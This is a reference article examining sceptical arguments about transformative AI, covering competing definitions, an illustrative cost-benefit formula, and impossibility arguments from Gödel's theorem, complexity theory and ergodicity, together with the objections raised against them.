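# Skeptical Arguments About Transformative AI: Whether It Is Feasible, What Side Effects It Has, and Whether It Is Worth Having

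## What transformative AI is and three objections to it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society or the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky defined the term in 2016 at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, to pick out the AI developments he thought most relevant to its work. Economists and forecasters have since adopted the term, but their definitions differ a good deal.

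People who doubt transformative AI make three different claims. The infeasibility claim is that nobody can build it, or that nobody can build it with present methods or by a given date, or that it would not have the economic effect people expect. The side-effect claim is that developing or using AI causes serious unintended harm, whatever its benefits. The net-value claim is that the combined costs and risks of transformative AI exceed its benefits. A critic may make all three claims in a single article, but each requires different evidence, and showing that one is true does not establish the others.

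### Competing definitions

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Because this leaves so much to judgement, he added a more detailed definition that any one of three developments would meet. First, AI systems could do, unaided, everything that human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. Second, they could perform the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages, at about the cost of employing people. Third, an AI technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons could become the main driver of such a transition.

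Readers tend to picture a smaller change than "transformative AI" refers to. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser attributes this partly to talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually means a far more modest change. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the shift that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than anything around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

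Some authors use "transformative" for smaller changes. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) distinguish three levels, all of which involve practically irreversible change. "Narrowly transformative" AI changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Plain "transformative" AI changes most of life, as electricity did. They reserve "radically transformative" for change on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions, the scale Karnofsky had in mind. Someone who expects AI to change life about as much as electricity did therefore expects transformative AI by their definition but not by Karnofsky's.

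A growth rate gives a more precise test. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that makes gross world product, the total output of the world economy, grow by about 20 to 30% a year. Her colleague Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, set the threshold for "explosive growth" at more than 30%, about ten times the present rate. World output now doubles every 20 to 30 years. Davidson notes in his *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* that at 30% a year it would double every two or three years. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) requires output in a year to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a quick recovery from a crash does not count.

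*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets a much lower bar. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the paper counts AI as transformative if it raises the growth of total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain, to at least three to five times the historical average. If that average were 1% a year, growth of 3 to 5% would qualify.

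Other definitions are based on which tasks AI can do and at what cost. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) use one from an Open Philanthropy essay contest: AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. They interpret this strictly, requiring that the systems already be at work on a large scale by the date in question, for no more than $25 an hour, including robot bodies and training. Driverless vehicles that took over every driving job would not qualify, and neither would an AI as intelligent as people that advised governments and wrote well-cited scientific papers but took outsized computing resources to run.

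People often confuse transformative AI with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Mark Gubrud first used the phrase in 1997, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), and Shane Legg coined it again independently in 2001. AGI is defined by what the AI can do, whereas transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world, a distinction that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also makes in its review of the forecasting literature. An AGI that costs more than the workers it could replace may change little, and Karnofsky allowed for AI that lacks many human abilities but transforms the world by speeding up a few important sciences.

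The meaning of AGI is unsettled. One definition from 2025 sets the standard at a "well-educated adult", but *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical problem that whoever claims a system performs at human level also chooses the tasks and the humans for the comparison, and can change the set of tasks afterwards. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Sceptics can also change the standard, by adding tasks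 each time a system masters the old ones.

### How the definition shifts the burden

How much a sceptic has to prove depends on the definition. The strict task definition requires AI to be general, cheap and widely used by a certain date, so the sceptic is right if any one of these conditions fails. Any one of three developments satisfies Karnofsky's detailed version, so a sceptic has to rule out all three, including a system that does only half of the world's paid work.

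The 30% growth test is probably the easiest to doubt. The research organisation RAND modelled one economy in which AI only assists people and another in which it can replace human workers completely. Yearly growth averaged 3.8 percentage points higher with full replacement, which RAND treats as an upper bound because it assumes safe and successful deployment. Such AI would presumably meet the task definition, but growth would fall far short of 30%. In a summary for Coefficient Giving, Davidson himself put the chance of explosive growth at only somewhat more than one-third, even if human-level AI arrives early enough in the century. So a person who calls transformative AI unlikely may mean that machines will never do most human work, or that they will do all of it while output grows by 7% a year. Evidence against the first view may not count against the second.

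### The burden of proof for each claim

The infeasibility claim comes in four strengths, and the strongest is that no machine could ever do it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who are themselves sceptical about the date, stress that defending this claim requires showing that every design will fail, including those nobody has yet imagined. Their example is a 1920 *New York Times* editorial that declared spaceflight impossible on the grounds that a rocket has nothing to push against in a vacuum. The writer had Newton's laws right but did not consider that a rocket pushes against the propellant it expels. They add that experts have been just as wrong by being too optimistic, predicting self-driving cars in 1958 and again in 2016.

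A more modest claim is that present methods, such as training large neural networks on human text, will not lead to transformative AI. To support this claim, a critic has to show that some failure comes from the method itself, because a failure of this year's system may be gone next year. The critic also has to say in advance which methods count as present ones. Otherwise "present methods" comes to mean whatever has not worked yet, and no result can contradict the claim.

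Claims about when transformative AI will arrive are forecasts, and careful forecasters give probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the probability of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%, but they think it rather likely by 2100, so their forecast does not support the view that it is impossible.

Finally, a sceptic can accept that highly capable AI will come but deny that it will change the economy much. This economic argument usually relies on a weak link, a task that production cannot do without and that limits total output however cheap the other tasks become. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek summarise work by the economist Ben Jones, who argues that physical experiments, regulatory approval and slow human adoption would hold innovation back even if machine intelligence were unlimited.

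| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Infeasible in principle | An argument that covers every possible machine | One machine that does what the argument rules out |
| Infeasible by present methods | A limit that comes from the method, not from the size or training of current systems | A system built by those methods that passes the limit |
| Not by a given date | Estimates for the remaining obstacles, from forecasters with a good record | Arrival before the date |
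| Feasible, with little economic effect | A weak link, and data showing that it holds | A lasting jump in growth that follows from the use of AI |
| Serious side effects | A comparison of outcomes with and without the AI | A precise comparison in which the harm is absent, trivial or due to something else |
| Negative net value | Benefits, costs and risks on one scale, with the weights stated | Better estimates that make the total positive under those weights |

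The side-effect claim is the easiest of the three to test, because millions of people already use AI and researchers can compare them with people who do not. But harm from today's chatbots is only weak evidence about transformative AI, which may work differently and reach people in other ways. Data alone cannot settle the net-value claim, because two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about how to weigh the lives of patients AI might cure against the existence of later generations.

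### How the claims bear on one another

Anyone who weighs the benefits of transformative AI against its harms assumes that it can be built. Economists make the same assumption in many of their studies. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledged that the technology's feasibility is uncertain, but asked contributors to a 2025 conference to suspend disbelief and assume it exists. Nick Bostrom and Charles Jones likewise assume that AI can be built when they calculate whether its benefits outweigh the risk of catastrophe.

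The political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, call the question whether AI will transform society "analytically prior" to the question whether the transformation will help or harm. That is true of the finished technology but not of the attempt, which has costs whether or not it succeeds. A formula makes the difference visible. It is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are invented:

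V = p[(1 − q)(B − S) − qL] − C

Here V is the expected net value of trying to build transformative AI, p is the chance of success, and q is the chance of catastrophe given success. B is the benefit if no catastrophe follows, S is the side effects that come with that benefit, and L is the loss in a catastrophe. C is the net cost of the attempt, including harms from systems built along the way.

Take p = 0.5, q = 0.1, B = 100, S = 20, L = 500 and C = 5. The benefit less side effects is 80, which with a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe is worth 72. The expected loss from catastrophe is 50. Success is therefore worth 22, half of that is 11, and after the cost of the attempt V comes to +6. Side effects that eat up a fifth of the benefit are thus compatible with a net gain. Three changes, each made alone, turn the total negative:

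- **p falls to 0.01.** V is −4.78. Success would still be worth 22, but it is so improbable that it no longer pays for the attempt.
- **S rises to 50.** V is −7.5. The benefit that survives the side effects is worth 45, too little to cover the expected loss of 50 from catastrophe.
- **q rises to 0.15.** V is −8.5. The benefit and the side effects are as they were, but the expected loss from catastrophe is now 75, against 68 on the other side.

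Doubts about feasibility do not always strengthen doubts about value. With q at 0.15, success is worth less than nothing, so the total improves from −8.5 to −5.07 when p falls to 0.01. At p = 0, only −C remains. A person who is sure that the project will fail can still object to it if the harms along the way exceed the benefits of the systems it produces. Fisher and Severini describe one such harm. States and companies that believe AGI is inevitable have a strong incentive to race for it, whether or not they are right.

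The formula leaves out a lot because it measures money, lives and liberty in the same unit, treats catastrophe as a single event of fixed size, and doesn't account for who gains and who loses.

### Doubt about power and doubt about danger

Fisher and Severini divide the debate into "transformationalists", who think that continued AI development will profoundly change society, and "skeptics", who doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations. Both camps have a strong and a weak wing. Strong transformationalists such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil regard the change as inevitable, while weak ones such as Bostrom regard it as likely. Weak skeptics also make long-range forecasts but expect different curves. Theodore Modis, for example, predicts S-curves that will level off instead of the exponential growth Kurzweil predicts. Strong skeptics distrust such forecasts altogether. Fisher and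 Severini count among them the philosopher Margaret Boden and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years.

Fisher and Severini say the camps differ over whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can forecast, and whether innovations will outpace bottlenecks. They consider none of these questions open to scientific proof. That seems fair for the claim that machine intelligence is impossible in principle, but too strong for the rest, because events can count against a forecast even when nobody can prove it in advance. For example, Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%, but Fisher and Severini report that use in the United States has since reached about 92%.

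This contrast is only about AI's power, so people who fear AGI and people who long for it are both transformationalists. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) focuses on doubts about danger, but its list of objections includes "Superintelligence is Impossible", a doubt about power, as well as "Superintelligence is Benevolence", a doubt about danger that presupposes superintelligence is possible. Some people hold only one of these doubts. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubt that transformative AGI will come soon but still regard AGI as a potential existential threat. The investor Marc Andreessen has high hopes for AI and dismisses those who warn against it as naive or self-interested.

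The economist Albert Hirschman sorted objections to progressive reform into three similar theses in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), in a passage that *Reactionary rhetoric* reproduces. According to the futility thesis, a reform will have no noticeable effect. According to the perversity thesis, it will worsen the condition it is meant to cure. According to the jeopardy thesis, the reform is not worth having because it endangers some earlier achievement. Futility corresponds to the infeasibility claim, especially the version in which AI arrives and the economy hardly changes. Perversity is a special case of the side-effect claim, which also covers harm to things the AI was not meant to improve. Jeopardy is close to the net-value claim.

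Recognising one of these patterns in an argument does not refute it, since some reforms did fail and others did damage things worth keeping. The scheme is more useful for checking consistency, because an action that has no effect cannot also make matters much worse. A critic who says that AI cannot do office work, and also that it will put office workers out of their jobs, has to drop one of these claims or explain why employers would replace people with a machine that cannot do their work.

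## Theoretical arguments that machines cannot match human intelligence

Some sceptics hold that no machine, or at least none that learns from data, could match human intelligence, however much money and computing power its builders had. A sound argument of this kind would make tests of actual systems unnecessary. Mathematicians, philosophers and cognitive scientists have proposed many such arguments, which appeal to different kinds of limit.

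### Five kinds of limit

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts these arguments using the theory of computation, the mathematical study of what algorithms can do and how quickly. He asks why each critic thinks language models, the systems behind chatbots, must fall short of human-level language.

| Kind of limit | The critic's claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
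| Uncomputable | No algorithm could do it, however long it ran | Ada Lovelace's remark in 1843 that the Analytical Engine, a planned mechanical computer, could not originate anything |
| Intractable | An algorithm exists but would take impractically long | Jerry Fodor's argument that thinking requires a solution to the "frame problem", roughly that of working out which beliefs a new event affects |
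| Unlearnable | A practical algorithm exists, but no feasible amount of data would lead a language model to it | Yann LeCun's argument that human-level language needs a model of the world, which language models lack |
| Not representable | A language model has no room for the algorithm | The comparison of language models to "stochastic parrots" that stitch common phrases together |
| Category error | Human language is not computation at all | Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's view that training on text alone cannot lead to meaning |

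Guerzhoy holds that many of these arguments are about what a neural network can learn, even when they seem to make a stronger claim. The reason is that universal approximation theorems show that a large enough network can approximate a very wide range of functions. A critic who says that language models have no model of the world therefore can't easily mean that a network is unable to represent one. It remains an open question whether training on text would produce one.

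New models can disprove claims about what machines cannot learn. In 2020, Bender and Koller took the failure of OpenAI's GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals" as a sign that no pure language model could do such sums. GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, could do them the same year.

Guerzhoy also found that even the arguments he could state precisely were far from proofs. They depend either on cognitive science that nobody has worked out or on results about the hardest cases of a problem, which imply little about typical cases.

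### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The best-known argument that human thought is uncomputable comes from the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who published it in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose, who developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). It starts from a theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. For any consistent system of axioms and rules that a computer could apply and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G about numbers that is true exactly when the system cannot prove it. Because the system is consistent, it cannot prove G, so G is true.

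Lucas argued that a machine that proves theorems amounts to such a system. A mathematician who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the machine's G is true, but the machine cannot prove it. The mathematician is therefore not that machine, and the same argument applies to any other machine.

The standard reply, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave in 1960 to an earlier version of the argument, is that Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if the system is consistent. The machine can prove this conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must also know that the system is consistent. It may be reasonable to assume this for the familiar axioms of arithmetic. But a program that captured everything a human mathematician can establish would be immensely complicated, and there is no reason to think a human could tell that it never contradicts itself. Human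 reasoning may not even be consistent, in which case the theorem does not apply to it. Lucas answered that people are fundamentally consistent because they withdraw contradictions once they notice them, but a machine could be programmed to do the same.

Guerzhoy notes that Penrose doesn't necessarily deny that thinking is computation in some sense. Penrose proposes that thinking may be a kind of computation that no Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can carry out. That is a hypothesis about physics, and Gödel's theorem does not establish it. The theorems that AI systems have recently proved don't settle the matter, because Penrose's argument already grants that machines can prove theorems within a formal system. The argument has little bearing on transformative AI, since very little paid work consists of recognising the truth of Gödel sentences.

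### A proof that nobody can learn human-like AI from data

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the clearest learnability argument. They offer a mathematical proof that machine learning cannot produce human-like AI in any practical amount of time. They accept, at least for the sake of argument, that thinking is a form of computation and therefore that an algorithm for human-like behaviour exists, but they claim that nobody can find it.

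They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can draw examples freely from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s with a behaviour b that a person might show in it, both written as strings of zeros and ones. Situations have length at most n, and Ingenia has room to store a program of length at most K. The task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program no longer than K that behaves approximately as people do.

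They set the standard for "approximately" very low. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set of those that people might show in situation s. A program that picked behaviours at random would be right with probability |B_s|/|B|. Ingenia's program A has to do only slightly better:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The learning method only has to find such a program with some probability δ(n). Both ε and δ may shrink as situations become longer, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. Suppose there are 1,024 possible behaviours, people might show 8 of them in any given situation, n is 100 and ε is 1/n². Random choice would be right 0.78% of the time, so Ingenia's program would have to be right 0.79% of the time.

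Ingenia has other advantages over real engineers. The data contain no errors, Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and a program that meets the standard certainly exists. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the task is intractable even under these conditions, the real task must be at least as hard.

The proof links AI-by-Learning to Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem already known to be hard. Each example in Perfect-vs-Chance pairs an n-bit string x with a single bit y. The solver knows that one of two cases holds and must decide which. In the perfect case, some fast program of length at most k predicts y from x without error. In the chance case, no program of length at most k, fast or slow, predicts y more than negligibly better than a coin toss.

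*NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022) proves that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, such as a filled-in sudoku grid. The result means that anyone with a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance could use it, with the help of random numbers, to solve every problem in NP quickly.

The argument then goes by contradiction:

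1. Suppose that some method M solves AI-by-Learning quickly.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its examples to M, treating the strings x as situations and the bits y as behaviours, with K equal to k. Since there are only two behaviours, random choice is right half the time.
3. Test the program that M returns on new examples. Repeat this a reasonable number of times and keep the best program.
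4. If the best program does non-negligibly better than one half, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

In the perfect case, a good program exists, so M will almost certainly find one that beats chance within the allotted tries. In the chance case, no such program exists. The procedure therefore gives the right answer with high probability, and it is fast if M is fast. But Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, so no fast procedure can solve it, and M cannot exist.

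The last step depends on an unproved assumption. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and most experts believe that P is not equal to NP. The proof requires the slightly stronger assumption that some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly even by methods that use random numbers and occasionally make mistakes.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even a substantial part of one such as language or reasoning. They call present systems "decoys", which look human-like in easy tests but fail careful ones. They argue that building the parts separately would not help, because anyone who could build all the parts and join them in practical time would have solved the original problem. Van Rooij went further in Computable, a Dutch computing trade publication, and called human-level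 AGI "impossible".

### Objections to the proof

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, accepts that the four steps work for some version of AI-by-Learning, but not for the version that concerns people, because D has two meanings. When van Rooij and colleagues describe Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, D can be any distribution that Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, as long as a computer can sample from it quickly, and M has to learn from it. Ingenia needs a method that learns from human examples, but the proof only rules out one that learns from every source of examples, and computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 that some functions are unlearnable.

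Guerzhoy illustrates the gap with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The proof uses no facts about people, so if "human behaviour" were replaced throughout with "the correct labels for ImageNet photographs", it would show equally well that no machine can learn to label them. Neural networks learned to do so in 2012. A similar substitution would appear to prove that no machine can learn to tell light images from dark ones.

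He also compares the proof to a mistake about logic puzzles. SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, is NP-hard, but puzzles in which each condition involves at most two variables are easy. So anyone who wants to show that a particular puzzle is hard has to look at that puzzle. Human behaviour is likewise a particular source of data, and it is highly structured. Chess moves follow the rules of chess, and sentences mostly follow a grammar.

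This objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. It also answers the claim that Ingenia's problem is easier than the real one. Clean data and a low standard make Ingenia's problem easier, but having to learn from arbitrary sources makes it harder, perhaps much harder.

Another difficulty is that Hirahara's hardness result depends heavily on the limit K on program length, and a human-like AI does not have to be the most compact program possible. In the perfect case of his construction, the hidden rule sets y according to whether the number of ones in certain positions of x is odd or even. Hirahara points out that a rule that fits the examples is easy to find by Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving simultaneous equations. The NP-hard part is deciding whether a sufficiently short program can express such a rule. On these instances, a longer program could predict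 every answer.

Guerzhoy takes no position on whether the proof can be repaired, but he describes the obstacles. A theorem about human behaviour needs a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, and van Rooij and colleagues say only that D contains it. One possible repair starts from the fact that people can carry out algorithms, including some that scramble their input so thoroughly that no learner could work out the rule from the results. Guerzhoy replies that people need pen and paper to do this. Learning may be much easier if the data include the written steps. Without them, the task becomes artificial, like predicting the messages of someone who encrypts them with a secret key.

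A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of every learning method to favour some patterns over others. Convolutional networks, for example, favour patterns that are common in natural images, so they learn well from photographs. Guerzhoy does not count this as an error in the existing proof, which covers all methods at once. Inductive bias matters once D is a particular distribution, because some method may suit that distribution.

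Whether a machine can learn the odd-or-even rule depends heavily on the method. *The subset parity learning problem*, an online explainer, presents the task as a game in which one player secretly chooses the positions and the other trains a neural network to find the rule. Gradient-based training, the standard way to train such networks, has practically no chance of finding it when the strings are long, but Gaussian elimination finds it easily from the same examples.

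Van Rooij and colleagues' claim that current AI systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard is also questionable. A chatbot that gave a sensible answer to one question in ten would do vastly better than a program that produced random strings. They can reply that short situations may be manageable but that performance must collapse as situations grow longer. That may be so, but an NP-hardness result describes how the computation required grows, not the length at which it becomes prohibitive. That length could be greater than that of any situation a person meets in a lifetime.

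Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to these objections. Guerzhoy mentions an online comment in which van Rooij suggests it matters that the proof covers only distributions a computer can sample quickly. Guerzhoy answers that this restriction still admits a great many distributions that look nothing like human behaviour. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, van Rooij and Guest again treat the intractability result as established.

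Part of their argument still holds. They argue that anyone who calls AGI inevitable should be able to show that a practical procedure for building it exists, and Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved that one does. This counts against companies that present AGI as certain, but much less against forecasters who call it likely, since a forecast needs evidence rather than proof.

### Complex systems and ergodicity

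Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith also conclude that AGI is impossible, but without relying on complexity theory. They first made the argument in their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. In October 2026, they restated it and answered some of their critics in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith 2026).

They argue that computers execute algorithms, which implement mathematical models, so a computer cannot reproduce the behaviour of a system that nobody can model adequately. They distinguish "logic systems", whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations, from "complex systems", which they think nobody can model adequately. Complex systems evolve, are never in equilibrium, behave differently in different contexts and have no stable set of possible states. A human being in a natural and social environment is one such system.

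The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity, which is defined here for systems that move from state to state by a fixed rule, where the rule preserves the probability assigned to each set of states. Such a system is ergodic if every set of states that it can neither enter nor leave has probability 0 or 1, so it does not split into separate regions that each trap whatever starts there. George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that in an ergodic system the average of a quantity over a long time, along a single path, equals its average over all possible states. In a non-ergodic system the two averages can differ, and what an observer sees along one path may depend on where the path began.

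Landgrebe and Smith take an example from Ole Peters, who works on ergodicity in economics. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so average wealth grows by 5% a round. But the wealth of a player who wins half the time is multiplied by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds, or √0.9 ≈ 0.949 a round, a loss of about 5%. After two rounds, a player who began with $100 has $225, $90, $90 or $36, with equal probability. The average is $110.25, though three of the four outcomes are losses. After 100 rounds, a few extremely lucky players raise the average to about $13,000, but a player who won exactly half the rounds has about 52 cents.

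Machine learning selects a function that makes few errors on past examples and is expected to make few on future ones. Statistical learning theory supports this expectation when past and future examples come from the same fixed distribution. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human intelligence and its environment are non-ergodic, so the data a system receives in use will always differ from its training data. If so, a low error rate in training would not guarantee good performance later. They infer that nobody can adequately sample human intelligence, and that AGI is therefore impossible.

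### Their answers to two objections

Defenders of neural networks often cite the universal approximation theorems, arguing that if intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, a large enough network can approximate it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorems guarantee that a suitable network exists, not that training will find it. They add that the theorems apply to fixed functions on bounded domains, while the domains of natural systems are open and shifting, and that there may be no stable function to approximate.

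The point about training is correct, and it shifts the dispute to learnability, as in Guerzhoy's classification. The point about domains seems weaker for language models, because a model that reads a limited amount of text at a time has a bounded domain. Things outside that text can still change, but that is a problem of missing information rather than of which functions a network can represent.

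The other objection, which comes from physics, is that a computer could simulate the brain because the brain is a physical system. It rests on the physicist David Deutsch's 1985 proposal that a universal computer, by which he meant a quantum computer, can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith reply that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, not a theorem. They also argue that nobody could obtain the governing equations and starting state of the brain's roughly 10^26 particles and of the environment it constantly interacts with, all of which a simulation would need. Finally, they argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one path of a non-ergodic system, so it would not predict an open environment.

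Copying a brain particle by particle would be difficult in practice, but as far as is publicly known, no leading AI company is trying to do it. Landgrebe and Smith's answer about prediction is harder to accept, because if a simulated brain could talk, learn and solve problems as well as the original, it would be a human-level AI whether or not it could forecast its environment. They describe themselves as strict materialists, so they cannot argue that the simulation would lack some non-physical ingredient.

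### From shifting data to impossibility

The step from "the data will shift" to "AGI is impossible" carries most of the weight, and there are several reasons to doubt it.

Non-ergodicity does not by itself make a process hard to learn. In the gamble the odds never change, and anyone who knows the two factors can calculate both the average outcome and the typical one. Or suppose someone picks one of two bent coins at random and tosses it forever. The process is non-ergodic because the long-run share of heads depends on which coin was picked, but a few hundred tosses would usually be enough to identify the coin. Landgrebe and Smith concede that the gamble does not carry over to real complex systems, which they say lack recurrent patterns. If so, it is the lack of patterns that would make machine learning fail, and the definition of ergodicity does not show that patterns are lacking. Human languages,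 physical surroundings and daily routines contain plenty of regularity.

A missing guarantee is also different from certain failure. Statistical learning theory gives sufficient conditions for good performance. When the conditions do not hold, a system may perform well or badly, and one has to look to find out. (Landgrebe and Smith do look at benchmark scores, which they consider unreliable, but they accept that bad benchmarks don't prove their thesis.)

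Landgrebe and Smith argue that the only way to build human-level AI is to emulate the human neurocognitive system. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a review of their book by a computer scientist at Smith's university, distinguishes emulation from simulation. A machine simulates a person's behaviour if it produces the same results by any means, and emulates it if it also goes through the same internal steps. Rapaport replies that most AI researchers are content with simulation, and that a machine only has to come within the range of human ability, not reproduce any particular person.

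Landgrebe and Smith expect more reliability from machines than people have. They write that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides. Rapaport answers that human drivers are far from perfect and that what matters is whether the cars would have fewer serious accidents. He also notes that engineers build steam engines, which Landgrebe and Smith's book includes among its examples of systems too complex to analyse fully.

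Rapaport's main complaint is that Landgrebe and Smith confuse two meanings of "cannot" in their book. They show at most that no known mathematical method can model complex systems, but their conclusion requires that no possible method can. To support this stronger claim, they cite the physicists Feynman and Heisenberg as having ruled out the necessary revolution in mathematics. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority, and observes that people before Newton and Leibniz could not have imagined calculus either. In their 2026 restatement, Landgrebe and Smith write that they do not think the human mind can create the required mathematics, but this is an opinion about future mathematicians and does not establish the stronger claim.

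Finally, the argument seems to rule out human learning. People also learn from a past that differs from the future they meet, so if a change in the data made competent behaviour impossible, people could not behave competently. Landgrebe and Smith hold that the brain can respond well to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and that this is what intelligence is. But then at least one physical system copes with the conditions that machines supposedly cannot handle. Landgrebe and Smith need to identify what enables the brain to cope and show that no machine could have it.

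Their best candidate is practical intelligence, the unconscious skill behind most of what people do. They say nobody could ever supply training data for it. Little of this skill does appear in written text, but a robot that acts and observes the results would collect relevant data. Experiments would have to show whether that data is enough.

### What evolution implies

Any argument that machines cannot match human intelligence has to allow for how that intelligence arose. Guerzhoy considers someone who believes that everything in nature is physical and that, if P is not NP, no physical process could tractably produce organisms with human-level language. Since evolution did produce such organisms, this person must conclude that either P equals NP or evolution succeeded through an exponentially unlikely accident.

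The accident is logically possible. It may have happened on one planet out of an unimaginable number, and only that planet's inhabitants are around to discuss it. Guerzhoy finds this much harder to believe than P = NP, which few specialists believe but some do. A critic who assumes, without saying so, that P is not NP to show what language models can never do may therefore be begging the question.

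A less dramatic response is to give up the claim that producing human-level intelligence is intractable. If P is not NP, no fast algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem. But evolution only had to find one kind of organism that did well in one kind of world, and it could do that whether or not P equals NP. The existence of people is therefore better evidence against the intractability claim than against the standard assumption that P is not NP.

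Evolution also produced human intelligence without a mathematical model of the brain. This counts against Landgrebe and Smith's premise that creating intelligence requires such a model. It also poses a difficulty for van Rooij and colleagues' claim that there is no way to automate the creation of minds.

Evolution took billions of years and an enormous number of organisms to produce human intelligence, so its success doesn't show that engineers could do the same within decades or at a reasonable cost. Dr. Ingenia learns from recordings of human behaviour, which evolution did not do, so nothing known about human origins rules out a limit that applies only to that method.

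### What a valid impossibility proof would need

Rapaport offers Alan Turing's work on the halting problem as a model of a real impossibility proof. Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. He assumed that such a program exists and derived a contradiction. Because this assumption covers all methods, he did not need to survey the known ones. He also defined the task precisely.

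A proof about human-level AI would need a precise definition of "human-level" that people themselves satisfy. One candidate is "indistinguishable from a human in conversation", but Guerzhoy notes that not every sceptic would accept it, and it is hard to express mathematically. He thinks any demonstration of a human-level language system would come before a formal proof that the system is human-level.

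The proof would then have to show that this particular task is hard, not just that it belongs to a family with some hard members. Complexity theory offers limited help here. Nobody has shown that learning is NP-hard when the learner may output any fast program, without a tight limit on length. Hirahara explains a serious obstacle that Applebaum, Barak and Xiao found in 2008. A proof by one standard type of reduction would overturn another widely held belief in complexity theory, that a tower of ever harder problem classes built on top of NP does not collapse. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) still describes the connection between learning and NP-hardness as "elusive".

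Researchers can show that unrestricted learning is hard if they assume that certain codes are unbreakable. A critic could start from that assumption, but would then have to show that ordinary human behaviour hides something like an unbreakable code, and that a machine must break it to be competent. Nobody has shown this, and it seems unlikely because people pick up most of one another's behaviour without a key.

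It also matters which learning methods a theorem covers. A theorem about imitation from recorded examples would not cover systems that run experiments, practise against each other, use tools or start with useful structure from their designers. If it did cover all of these, anyone defending it would have to explain why the same reasoning does not apply to a child, who starts with structure from evolution and learns a language within a few years.

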